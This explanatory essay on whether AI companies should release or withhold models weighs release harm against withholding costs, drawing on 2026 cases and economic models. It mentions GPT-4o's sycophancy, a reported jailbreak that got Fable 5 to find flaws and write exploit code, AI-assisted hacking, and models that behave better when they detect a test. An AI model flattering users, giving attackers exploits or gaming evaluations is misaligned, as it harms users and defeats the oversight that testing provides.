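OpenAI could have caught the problem with a deployment gate that tested for sycophancy and did not let good ratings override a failure. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that OpenAI told its testers to focus on tone and style but gave them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but people in a live comparison liked the new version, and OpenAI released it. They liked it because of the same preference for flattery that made the update harmful.

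Character.AI's problems lasted much longer. The company ran a service on which people talk to invented characters, and it faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who had used it. It opened the service to the public in 2022 but did not bar under-18s from open-ended conversations until November 2025. Because it hosted the service itself, it could have done so at any time to prevent further harm, although it could not undo the deaths.

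*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Futurism, 2026) reports that Character.AI, once valued at over $1 billion, declared bankruptcy in October 2026. In December, the company announced that a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval. It is unclear how much of the fall in value the lawsuits caused. Either way, a company's losses are a poor measure of *L*, which should count the harm to users and their families.

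Testing individual answers before release would probably have missed this danger, which could build up over months of conversation. A pre-release review that also covered who would use the product, and for how long, might have led the company to exclude minors from the start.

Withdrawing a single product would not have stopped the AI-assisted attacks that British organisations reported in autumn 2026. The attackers used software that lets a model run hacking tools by itself. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that they combined it with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. A hosted provider could close a reseller's accounts, but nobody could withdraw the open models. One of the hacking programs, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission. The total damage is hard to establish because victims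 seldom publish their losses.

A gate might not have caught this either. The NCSC said the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that their tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. The models made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. A company that asks only whether its model makes a new kind of attack possible will miss the harm from a larger number of familiar attacks.

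### Why rare catastrophes dominate the estimate

In the invented example, the pandemic accounts for $100 million of the $114 million total, although it is the least likely event. Its added frequency is 20,000 times lower than that of the ransom attacks, but its loss is 200,000 times higher. The worst outcomes often make up most of the estimated harm from powerful models, because their severity outweighs their low probability.

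The pandemic figure is also the least certain, and a tenfold error in the added probability is quite possible. The total would fall to $24 million if that probability were ten times lower and exceed $1 billion if it were ten times higher. Doubling the added number of ransom attacks would raise the total by only $10 million.

Companies can count ransom attacks, but they have no record of AI-assisted pandemics. A short period without a disaster is weak evidence that one is unlikely. An event with a 26 percent annual probability would still have about a 5 percent chance of not happening in ten years. Ruling out an annual probability of 0.1 percent with the same confidence would take roughly 3,000 years without the event, and models change far too quickly for such a record to apply.

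The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) asked specialists for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent, which rose to 1.5 percent if a model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. It fell back to 0.4 percent if models also had safeguards and orders for synthetic DNA had to be screened.

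If one unprotected release caused that whole increase for six months, it would add 0.6 percentage points to the risk, or at least 600 expected deaths. That is an extreme assumption, because the specialists were judging AI progress in general rather than one company's product. Nobody can check their answers against past cases. Most of them expected models to take years to reach that level on the virology test, but one had already reached it.

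One objection is that anyone can justify withholding any model by imagining a large enough disaster. A company can guard against this by breaking each catastrophe into the steps needed to cause it and testing whether the model helps with them. If a model without safeguards fails at a necessary step, even when skilled testers have plenty of time and good tools, releasing it adds little to the risk, however terrible the outcome. If the model passes those tests, the company loses its best reason for estimating that release would barely raise the probability of that catastrophe.

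The company then has to work with a range of probabilities. It can present the total with and without the catastrophe, so that one uncertain number does not hide the rest. It can also ask how large the added probability would have to be to change its decision, which may be easier to judge than the probability itself. An error matters more when the harm is irreversible. A company that underestimates sycophancy can withdraw the model within days, but withdrawing a model will not stop a pandemic that it helped cause.

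## Estimating what withholding costs

A company can estimate the cost of withholding a model more confidently than the harm of releasing it, because it has records of sales and earlier launches. The common mistake is to count everything the model would have sold, which overstates the cost because many of the buyers already pay for one of the company's older models and most of them will keep paying while they wait.

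### The cost of a delay

For a delay of *d* days, the cost is:

*C* = *d* × (*n* − *k* − *w* + *u*) + *P*

- *n* is what the new model would sell in a day.
- *k* is the part of those sales that the company makes anyway, because customers keep using its older models.
- *w* is the daily value of the computing power that withholding frees, whether the company saves money on it or puts it to other work.
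- *u* is what users and other people lose each day, beyond the price they would have paid.
- *P* is the later profit the company loses from customers who leave during the delay and do not come back.

*C* is an estimate of *V − K*, the value lost by withholding the model. The forgone revenue is *d* × (*n* − *k*), the new model's sales minus what the older models continue to earn.

The invented company from the harm estimate expected a rival to match its model in six months. In this example, whose figures are also invented, the company withholds the model for that whole period, or 180 days.

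| Item | Per day | Over 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of the new model (*n*) | $2.0 million | $360 million |
| Sales the older models keep (*k*) | −$1.4 million | −$252 million |
| **Forgone revenue** | $0.6 million | $108 million |
| Computing power freed (*w*) | −$0.2 million | −$36 million |
| Later profit from lost customers (*P*) | – | $20 million |
| **Cost to the company** | – | $92 million |
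| Benefits lost by others (*u*) | $0.3 million | $54 million |
| **Total cost** | – | $146 million |

Withholding the model costs this company about a quarter of the revenue it would have earned from the model. Including other people's losses, the total is about 40 percent of that revenue.

The formula leaves out the value of the company's own use of the model, because staff can use it whether or not customers can. That value is lost only if the company also stops using the model internally or never trains it. If a model is valuable mainly because it helps build the next one, delaying its training may lose far more value than withholding it from customers.

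The company can estimate *k* from its last launch by checking how much sales of its older models fell when the new one came out. If they fell by $1.4 million a day, withholding the new model would have preserved about that much in daily sales. A young company with nothing else to sell has a *k* of zero, so the same delay hurts it far more than it would hurt an established competitor.

The value of *w* depends on how busy the company's chips are. If customers are waiting for capacity, the chips that would have run the new model can serve older ones at a profit, but if demand is weak, those chips sit idle and the company still pays for them. Large developers sign contracts for computing power years ahead. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion, so a long delay that left much of that capacity unused would be very expensive.

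*P* is the hardest term to estimate. It may be close to zero while no rival has anything better, then jump when one does. It can even be negative if holding a model back gives the company a reputation for care that later brings in customers.

### How quickly a model loses its value

New models soon have competition, so the days just after a model is ready are usually its most valuable. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a report for investors, gives leads on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) a half-life of 6 to 12 months. Suppose the daily forgone revenue shrinks at the same rate, starting when the model is ready. A delay of *d* days then loses this share of everything the model would have added to the company's sales:

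1 − 2^(−*d*/*h*)

Here *h* is the half-life in days.

| Length of delay | Share lost if the half-life is 6 months | Share lost if it is 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 15% | 8% |
| 3 months | 29% | 16% |
| 6 months | 50% | 29% |
| 12 months | 75% | 50% |

Under these assumptions, a company loses everything the release would have added only if it withholds the model permanently, and even then it can still sell its older models and use the new one internally. But a one-year delay may lose most of the model's commercial value, so the company may do better to skip the release and work on the successor.

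A lead on benchmarks only roughly predicts sales. If no rival is close, the lead does not shrink during the delay, and the company mostly receives the same money later. A model whose value depends on being first in a new market could lose that value much faster than the table suggests.

Existing customers are also slow to leave. PitchBook estimated that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had 54 percent of the business market for AI coding and brought in $2.5 billion a year. Customers have built it into the systems that test and approve their software, so they do not easily switch to a competitor's better model. PitchBook points out that these switching costs outlast any lead on benchmarks. Switching costs protect a company that delays a release, but also make it harder to win back a customer who has already moved to a competitor.

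### What other people lose

When a model is withheld, users lose less than the full value of the work it would have done, because they keep the money they would have spent and may have an alternative. Suppose a small firm would have paid $1,000 for work worth $1,500 to it. Without the model, it keeps its $1,000 and is $500 worse off. If an older model would still have left it $300 ahead, it loses only $200. This applies the reasoning behind marginal harm to benefits.

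Withholding a model from researchers usually delays the benefits of their work. If a new treatment would save 1,200 lives a year, a one-month delay means about 100 more deaths. However, the loss is that large only if lack of the model was holding up the research. A drug also has to go through trials and approval, and a month saved in research may be lost waiting for them.

Companies can share some of these benefits without releasing a model by using it for their own research and publishing the results. However, outside scientists still cannot use it to work on their own problems, and they may know of valuable questions that nobody at the company would think to ask.

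Withholding a model prevents defenders from using it to find and fix flaws in their systems. The estimate of harm from release may already include this lost benefit, since a release that helps defenders lowers the number of attacks. A company that subtracts the benefit from the harm of release and also adds it to the cost of withholding counts it twice.

A company's accounts do not record any of these losses, so *u* is easy to leave out. The accounts would also omit most of the harm from a release, because it would fall on people outside the company. An estimate that counts only the losses from withholding or only the harm from release will be biased.

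### The forced withdrawal of June 2026

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. The withdrawal provides a rough test of what withholding models costs.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic put on sale on 9 June, was the company's first Mythos-class model for the general public (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). Anthropic built it on Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model for cybersecurity work.

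At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order that used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed on sale.

The government's letter did not explain the security concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around the model's safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware, Amazon researchers had reported the technique. They had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

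Anthropic thought the order was out of proportion because the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also said testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. If Anthropic is right, the withdrawal prevented very little additional harm. But the company had an obvious interest in saying so, and a jailbreak that exposes minor flaws might also expose serious ones.

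The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports that Anthropic promised in exchange to look for security problems and fix them, contribute to standards for later models, and tell the government when it found people using its models maliciously. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, but customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer.

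Anthropic has not published how many sales or customers it lost, but its second-quarter revenue gives some idea of the scale. Hill's *Anthropic files to go public and bets safety can survive Wall Street* gives revenue of $4.8 billion for the first three months of 2026 and an early-June forecast of $10.9 billion for the next three. Anthropic later reported $16.3 billion for the two quarters together, which implies about $11.5 billion for the second. It therefore beat the forecast even though all 18 full days of the withdrawal fell in that quarter.

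The withdrawal may still have cost Anthropic revenue, since sales might otherwise have beaten the forecast by more. Revenue for the quarter averaged about $126 million a day. If Fable 5 would have brought in a fifth of that, 18 days without it would have cost about $450 million in gross sales. If customers had spent half of that money on Anthropic's older models instead, the lost revenue would have been about $225 million, or 2 percent of the quarter's total. Both fractions are guesses, but even a much larger loss would have left Anthropic with most of its revenue.

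Anthropic might have been unable to make some of the lost sales anyway. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 redeployed* (2026), it told most subscribers that they could spend only half of their weekly usage on Fable 5 for the first week, and would have to buy credits after that. Anthropic had good reason to win customers back at the time, so these limits suggest that it was short of computing power. If so, the withdrawal would have freed chips for other paying customers.

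This episode differs from an ordinary decision to withhold a model. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few businesses had come to depend on it. Those that had were cut off without warning, which damages trust more than never launching. On the other hand, customers could blame the government instead of Anthropic. The order also took the models away from some of Anthropic's own staff, who would have kept access if the company had chosen not to release them. The episode is decent evidence that an established company can survive a short interruption to its best product, but we can infer little from it about a long one.

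### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's share prospectus appeared on 26 October 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that revenue in the first half of the year was 14 times higher than the $1.16 billion of a year earlier. For part of that half-year, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model, from general sale. This evidently did not stop the company from growing, but the revenue total doesn't show how much faster it would have grown otherwise.

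The prospectus also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but this has almost nothing to do with caution. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss* (2026) attributes $72.4 billion of the loss to changes in the value of financing instruments. Mowshowitz explains that the company's rising value forced it to revalue notes it had issued to investors, and that the business brought in $3.9 billion in cash. By his count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so it can afford a delay that would bankrupt a smaller company.

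Revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter, the first after the withdrawal, to $16.8 billion. It had more than doubled in the quarter before. Customers who no longer trusted Anthropic to keep its models available could have caused part of the slowdown. But Mowshowitz offers other explanations: people disliked several of Anthropic's models, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and Fable had problems with how it retained customers' data. Summer may also be a slow season. The quarterly totals are not enough to separate these causes.

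Anthropic has legal room to put safety before sales. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance investors' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust elects most of the board. Shareholders who thought Anthropic was withholding too many models would therefore find it very hard to force a release.

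Anthropic also warned investors that releasing models could cost them money. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people might use it for malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure. The company also said the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Withholding a model therefore forgoes revenue but also avoids some lawsuits and uninsured losses. The company can subtract these avoided losses from the cost of withholding when it assesses its own finances. A comparison that already counts the victims' losses as harm should not count them again.

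Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in order to sound like a normal company. On his reading, it told investors that it would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. He also says Anthropic's business plan depends on using models to build better models, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Such a plan makes internal use extremely valuable, and a company keeps that use when it withholds a model from customers but not when it delays training.

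### A share price that rose

A month later, Anthropic did slow down without waiting for its rivals. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). They closed up 15.86 percent, which valued the company at $1.42 trillion, $190 billion more than on the previous trading day.

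The size of the rise in Anthropic's market value is a reason to doubt that investors reward caution. At the third quarter's rate, the company's entire revenue for six weeks would be about $7.7 billion, and its market value rose by around 25 times that amount. Something other than the cost of a six-week delay must explain most of the rise.

정 (2026) notes in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, a Korean report on the day's trading, that some analysts thought the safety measures had increased trust in Anthropic. But the shares had fallen below their initial price the week before, and bargain hunters seem to have been buying. Reuters had also reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Shares in security companies rose sharply, with Cloudflare up 11.9 percent, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, gained 7.4 percent.

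Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks and were moving a lot anyway. They had gained almost 11 percent on the Friday before, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). The trading history was too short to show how much the shares normally moved in a day, so nobody could tell how much of the rise came from one announcement.

The announcement was not about a finished model that customers were waiting to buy, either. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the current models stayed on sale. The delay had costs of its own, since Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to work such as alignment and security. A share price also reflects only what investors expect to earn, so even if they had been right that the delay would make Anthropic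 richer, the price would not have measured what its users would lose.

### The chatbots that came before ChatGPT

Two earlier cases suggest that withholding can cost much more when a market is new.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. It used the model for safety research instead of releasing it, partly because it did not want to speed up a race between AI companies. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November that year, and within about two months it had an estimated 100 million users. Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023, saying that the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. Amodei later said that waiting had been commercially very expensive and that the company had probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of it.

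Google had been holding back chatbots for longer. It described one called Meena in January 2020 and a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, but did not open either to the general public as a product. After ChatGPT appeared, Google's managers told staff that a chatbot's mistakes could do more damage to the reputation of a company its size than to a start-up's. Google released its chatbot Bard in March 2023.

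Google's leaders have since given different accounts of what went wrong. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, said in 2025 that the company would probably have launched a chatbot some months later anyway, and that its version had not yet been good enough. Sergey Brin, a co-founder, said later that year that Google had "messed up" by investing too little in the technology and had been too scared to show people chatbots that said foolish things.

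Google also lost Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on its chatbots and wanted to release them. They left in 2021 and founded Character.AI. In 2024, Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed the start-up's technology and brought both men back. This is one of the few dollar figures available for a consequence of withholding a model, although it covers the technology as well as the two engineers. Lawsuits later filed against Character.AI over the deaths of young users suggest that Google's caution had some basis.

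In the formula, *k* was zero for Anthropic because it had no older products in 2022. *P* was large for both companies because millions of people got used to using ChatGPT before they had seen an alternative. Neither company has published an estimate of the revenue it lost.

Hindsight probably exaggerates the loss. Nobody knew in 2022 that a chatbot would become so popular so quickly, and an early Claude or LaMDA might have failed. Brin's complaint about investment also suggests that Google would have been behind even with a bolder launch policy. And Anthropic, despite losing one market, built a large business selling to companies and programmers. Still, these cases are a reason not to assume that a few months' delay costs a company only a few months' sales.

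### Has Anthropic given up revenue for its mission?

In his November essay, Amodei said that Anthropic had given up revenue for its mission but gave no dates or amounts, so readers have to check the statement against what they know of the company's history.

Anthropic withheld the first Claude from release in 2022. In April 2026, it withheld Mythos Preview from general sale, and it did not offer the public a model of that class until Fable 5 came out two months later. It also refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. That dispute was about how a customer could use a model, not whether to release one, but it is the clearest case of Anthropic losing an identifiable customer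 on principle.

It is less clear that Anthropic ended up poorer overall. In the same essay, Amodei argues that responsible practices attract talented staff, and sometimes customers and favourable press. If he is right, these benefits offset some of the revenue that Anthropic gives up. Nolan similarly wrote in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (2026) that withholding Mythos could pay off in the long run. Anthropic was worth around $380 billion at the time, and its value had almost quadrupled by the end of November. The AI boom surely explains much of that increase, but the increase is still hard to reconcile with the idea that withholding Mythos did serious damage.

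Amodei also has reasons to stress what Anthropic has sacrificed. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the months before he wrote, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. His claim is believable about individual sales, since a company earns nothing from selling a model it withholds. To show that Anthropic gave up revenue overall, he would have to publish the sales it expected before each decision and how many customers it then lost or gained.

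## Comparing harm prevented with value lost

A company should withhold a model when it estimates that *M*, the marginal harm of a release, is greater than *C*, the total cost of withholding.

For the invented company whose rival was six months behind, the marginal harm of release was $114 million and the total cost of withholding was $146 million, so it should release its model. The company guessed that an unprotected release would raise the annual probability of a pandemic by 1 in 1,000. If the increase would be more than 1.32 in 1,000, it should withhold the model. Nobody can estimate the probability that precisely, so finding the point at which withholding becomes worthwhile is more useful than relying on a single guess.

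### The break-even probability

Suppose one possible disaster accounts for nearly all the harm. If the disaster would cost *L*, and withholding the model makes it less likely by Δ*p*, then withholding prevents an expected harm of Δ*p* × *L*. This is worth the cost when:

Δ*p* > *C* / *L*

*C* / *L* is the break-even probability, the reduction in the chance of a harm at which withholding just pays for its cost.

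In another invented example, a company's new model would add $10 billion a year to its sales at a 50 percent profit margin, so a 60-day delay would cost it $0.82 billion in profit. The company fears that the release could lead to a disaster costing $100 billion. The break-even probability is $0.82 billion divided by $100 billion, or 0.8 percent.

The delay has to reduce the chance of disaster by that much, not just postpone the disaster. If the model has a 3 percent chance of causing the disaster, the company would have to use the 60 days to lower that to about 2.2 percent, for example by improving its safeguards. If a rival released a similar model in that time, the reduction would be smaller.

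The calculation so far includes only the company's lost profit. If the delay also costs users $1.64 billion in benefits, the total cost is $2.47 billion and the break-even probability rises to 2.5 percent.

The company would not pay for the whole disaster, either. If it expected to bear 5 percent of the harm through lawsuits and lost customers, the disaster would cost it $5 billion. Its lost profit is 16 percent of that amount, so its break-even probability is 16 percent.

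| What the calculation counts | Cost of the delay | Loss in a disaster | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's profit and all of the harm | $0.82 billion | $100 billion | 0.8% |
| Everyone's losses and all of the harm | $2.47 billion | $100 billion | 2.5% |
| The company's profit and its own share of the harm | $0.82 billion | $5 billion | 16% |

### Why the company's answer can differ from society's

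Suppose the 60-day delay would make the disaster 5 percentage points less likely. The delay would prevent $5 billion of expected harm at a total cost of $2.47 billion, so people as a whole would be about $2.5 billion better off. But the company would give up $0.82 billion to save itself an expected $0.25 billion, so if it cared only about profit, it would release the model.

The same conflict arises whenever the reduction is between 2.5 and 16 percentage points. This is the basic case for outside rules, because a company could agree with everyone else about the probability and still profit from a release that does more harm than good. Some companies might withhold the model anyway, but the people at risk would then be relying on those companies' goodwill.

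If the law made the company pay for the full $100 billion of harm, its break-even probability would fall to 0.8 percent. It would then sometimes withhold models that society would be better off having, because it would pay for all the harm but receive only a third of the benefits. In this example, making it liable for a third of the harm would bring its break-even probability into line with society's. But the company would need $33 billion to pay its share. If it had only $10 billion to lose, its break-even probability would be 8.2 percent, even if it legally owed more.

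### Testing before release

A company can often test a model further before deciding whether to release it, so the company rarely has to choose between releasing the model today and never releasing it.

In a second invented example, 5 percent of models like the company's are unsafe, and releasing an unsafe one causes $40 billion of harm. A release is worth $3 billion if it happens now, or $2.2 billion if the company first delays it for tests. The tests catch 80 percent of unsafe models but also block 10 percent of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, the results would be:

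| | Safe models | Unsafe models |
|---|---|---|
| Passed and released | 855 | 10 (false passes) |
| Blocked | 95 (false blocks) | 40 |

Releasing a model now is worth $3 billion minus a 5 percent chance of losing $40 billion, or $1.0 billion on average. If the company tests first, it has an 86.5 percent chance of releasing the model, which would then be worth $2.2 billion, for an average of $1.9 billion. Subtracting $0.4 billion for the remaining 1 percent chance of releasing an unsafe model leaves $1.5 billion. Never releasing the model yields nothing. Testing first is therefore the best choice, even though the tests are slow and sometimes pass unsafe models or fail safe ones.

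Of the 135 blocked models, 95 are safe, so a company whose model is blocked would probably be right to think it safe. The company would still lose nearly $10 billion on average by releasing it, because releasing a dangerous model costs about 17 times as much as blocking a safe one.

If the tests caught only half of the unsafe models, testing first would be worth $0.94 billion, slightly less than releasing immediately. A model that behaves better when it detects a test could lower the catch rate to that level without the company knowing.

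The company may also be wrong about how common unsafe models are. The next table changes only that figure.

| Share of models that are unsafe | Release now | Test first | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2.6 billion | $1.9 billion | $0 |
| 5% | $1.0 billion | $1.5 billion | $0 |
| 30% | −$9.0 billion | −$0.9 billion | $0 |

Testing first is the best choice if between 3.3 and 21 percent of models are unsafe. Outside that range, in the cases shown, it is never more than $0.9 billion worse than the best choice, whereas releasing now could be $9 billion worse. Ziosi and colleagues describe robust decision making, a method planners use for climate and disaster risks. Planners test each option against many possible futures instead of relying on one forecast. A company that cannot agree on how likely a model is to be unsafe could still use this method to choose testing.

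### Option value

Testing is useful because the company can still choose afterwards whether to release the model. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open while information arrives. Arrow and Fisher developed the idea for decisions about the natural environment in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Henry published a similar result the same year.

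The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that its owner could clear for farming. The owner knows what the crops would be worth but not what the forest is worth, since it might contain valuable genetic information. If the owner leaves the forest standing for one period, clearing it after that would bring a total of 140. Keeping it would bring 320 if the genetic information turns out to be valuable and 60 if it does not. An owner who waits can therefore keep the forest in the good case and clear it in the bad one, a choice that is lost if the forest is cleared at the start.

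Waiting has this extra value only if the owner is uncertain about the outcome, at least one of the choices is hard to reverse, and waiting brings new information. A company that withholds a model for six months without testing it, improving it or learning anything else relevant gains no option value.

In the testing example, waiting is worth $0.5 billion more than releasing now. The test results are worth $1.3 billion to a company that has already decided to wait, but the delay costs $0.8 billion. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, shows that economists have two measures with similar names, one for the value of learning and one for the net value of waiting. Anyone who quotes the $1.3 billion as a reason to wait still has to subtract the cost of the delay.

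Irreversible losses can also count against waiting. Postponing climate policy until the science improves may allow irreversible warming, although the OECD notes that people have argued for postponement because money spent on cutting emissions is hard to recover. With AI, releasing open weights is irreversible, but so is the death of a patient who needed a treatment that the model would have helped to develop.

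Option value may also matter less than ordinary estimates of harm and benefit. The OECD describes a study in which Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified conserving more of Costa Rica's forests, but affected the decision considerably less than standard questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. The OECD found too few studies to say whether this is generally true. A company should therefore not expect option value to justify withholding a model when the case for doing so is otherwise weak.

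### The case for learning by releasing

Iterative deployment means releasing models in steps and using what happens after each release to improve the next. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying that he believed AI's risks were real but that the only way to deal with them properly was to "ship product and learn".

One argument against waiting is that a company can learn some facts only from real use. Testers cannot reproduce what hundreds of millions of people will ask for, or how their behaviour will change after months with a chatbot. Attackers may think of methods that the company's red-teamers did not. If the missing information can come only from users, waiting does not provide it and so has no option value.

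Releasing a model can even preserve a choice, if the company can later withdraw the model. In the testing example, an unsafe release costs $40 billion. If the company could notice the problem and withdraw the model after only a tenth of that harm, or $4 billion, releasing now would be worth $2.8 billion, compared with $1.9 billion for testing first. Releasing now would be better as long as withdrawal kept the harm below about $27 billion. These figures ignore the sales that the company would lose by withdrawing the model.

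Iterative deployment is reasonable for a hosted chatbot that might turn out irritating or too eager to please, because the company can spot the problem within days and restore the older version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Until then, however, users are exposed to the flawed version.

The argument fails when the company would learn about the danger from a disaster. If a model might help someone start a pandemic, withdrawing it after the pandemic began would not undo the harm. The argument also fails for open weights, because the company can learn from the release but can't reverse it. Even with a hosted model, the harm can appear too late for withdrawal to work, as the rise in AI-assisted attacks in Britain did.

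A company should therefore work out which uncertainty matters most to its decision. If a laboratory test could resolve it, the company should usually run the test before deciding. If only real use could resolve it, the decision depends on how much harm could happen before the company notices and whether withdrawing the model would stop that harm. A model may raise both kinds of uncertainty, so a company that is unsure how people will use it for ordinary work should still test whether it would help someone with weapons.

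### Economic models of slower adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) uses a mathematical model to study how fast an economy should adopt a technology like AI. Every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology might lead to a disaster, and some of the sectors using it would then be unable to switch back. The damage would be proportional to the new technology's power.

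In their model, a sector should adopt the new technology when:

gain now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss

- *μ* is the probability that the technology will ever lead to a disaster, given that none has happened yet.
- *λ* is the rate at which the disaster would arrive if there is going to be one.
- *η* is the probability that the sector could not switch back.
- The loss is the present value of what the sector and everyone it harms would lose if it could not switch back.

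Acemoglu and Lensman use a starting value of 20 percent for *μ*, 5 percent a year for *λ* and 50 percent for *η*. Multiplied together, these give a 0.5 percent chance per year that a sector using the technology ends up stuck with it after a disaster. As years pass without a disaster, people slowly become more confident that one will never come. After 20 such years, *μ* is still about 8 percent.

The best policy is therefore gradual adoption, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises annual growth from 2 to 2.6 percent, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent. Faster progress slows adoption when the possible damage is large, because that damage also grows faster and because most of the benefits lie so far in the future that a short delay loses relatively little. In sectors where the possible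 damage is small, faster progress speeds up adoption.

These long delays depend heavily on the assumptions. The old and new technologies are assumed to start out equally good, so waiting loses nothing at first. Future losses are also discounted by 4 percent a year, which barely offsets damage that grows by 3.8 percent. For the most dangerous sectors, the assumed loss is about 2,000 years of current output, but about 340 years when growth is 2.6 percent. The result is better evidence for adopting dangerous uses last than for any particular length of delay. It also concerns the spread of a technology through a whole economy, which a 60-day delay by one company would hardly affect.

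Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private firms adopt the technology too fast if they bear only part of the damage, for the same reason that the invented company has a break-even probability of 16 percent. Firms may even adopt it in the wrong sectors first. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A separate tax for each sector would solve the problem, but to set these taxes the government would need to know a lot about every sector. Without them, it could still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looked low enough.

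Acemoglu and Lensman assume in their model that people learn about the technology's danger at the same speed whether every sector uses it or none does. They accept that early adoption might speed up learning, which could justify experiments in a few sectors.

Guerreiro and colleagues model a developer who can sell an AI product to everyone straight away or first try it on a limited number of users. A larger trial is more likely to reveal how harmful the product is, but it also exposes more people. After the trial, the developer either sells the product to everyone or withdraws it. They assume that the developer bears only part of the harm to others and expects that harm to be smaller than society does.

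This optimism limits what taxes and lawsuits can achieve. A developer that expects no harm will not worry about paying for it later. The government could instead charge a tax in advance, but it would have to know what the developer believes to set the right amount, and the developer could pay less by pretending to be worried. Guerreiro and colleagues find that direct control works better. The regulator allows an immediate release if the expected harm is low enough. Otherwise, it requires a trial with a limited number of users, then approves the product or orders its withdrawal.

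An earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), instead found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough, and recommended combining testing with liability for harm. Because the conclusion changed, neither version should be treated as settled advice. The newer result also depends on judging every outcome by society's beliefs about the risk and assuming that the regulator shares them. If the developer's beliefs were more accurate, the regulator could block a useful product or approve a harmful one.

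The 2026 version also covers a release that cannot be reversed. A trial on users is useless in that case, because the developer could not act on the results. The regulator should compare the expected benefits and harms and allow or forbid the release. A company considering open weights is in a similar position, except that it can also test its model before anyone outside uses it. The paper's analysis leaves out this earlier testing for simplicity, so it also leaves out most of the option value in the testing example.

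### False passes and false blocks in drug approval

Drug regulators have made decisions like these for decades, so researchers can compare the harm from approving a useless or dangerous drug (a false pass) with the harm from keeping a good one from patients (a false block). In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines.

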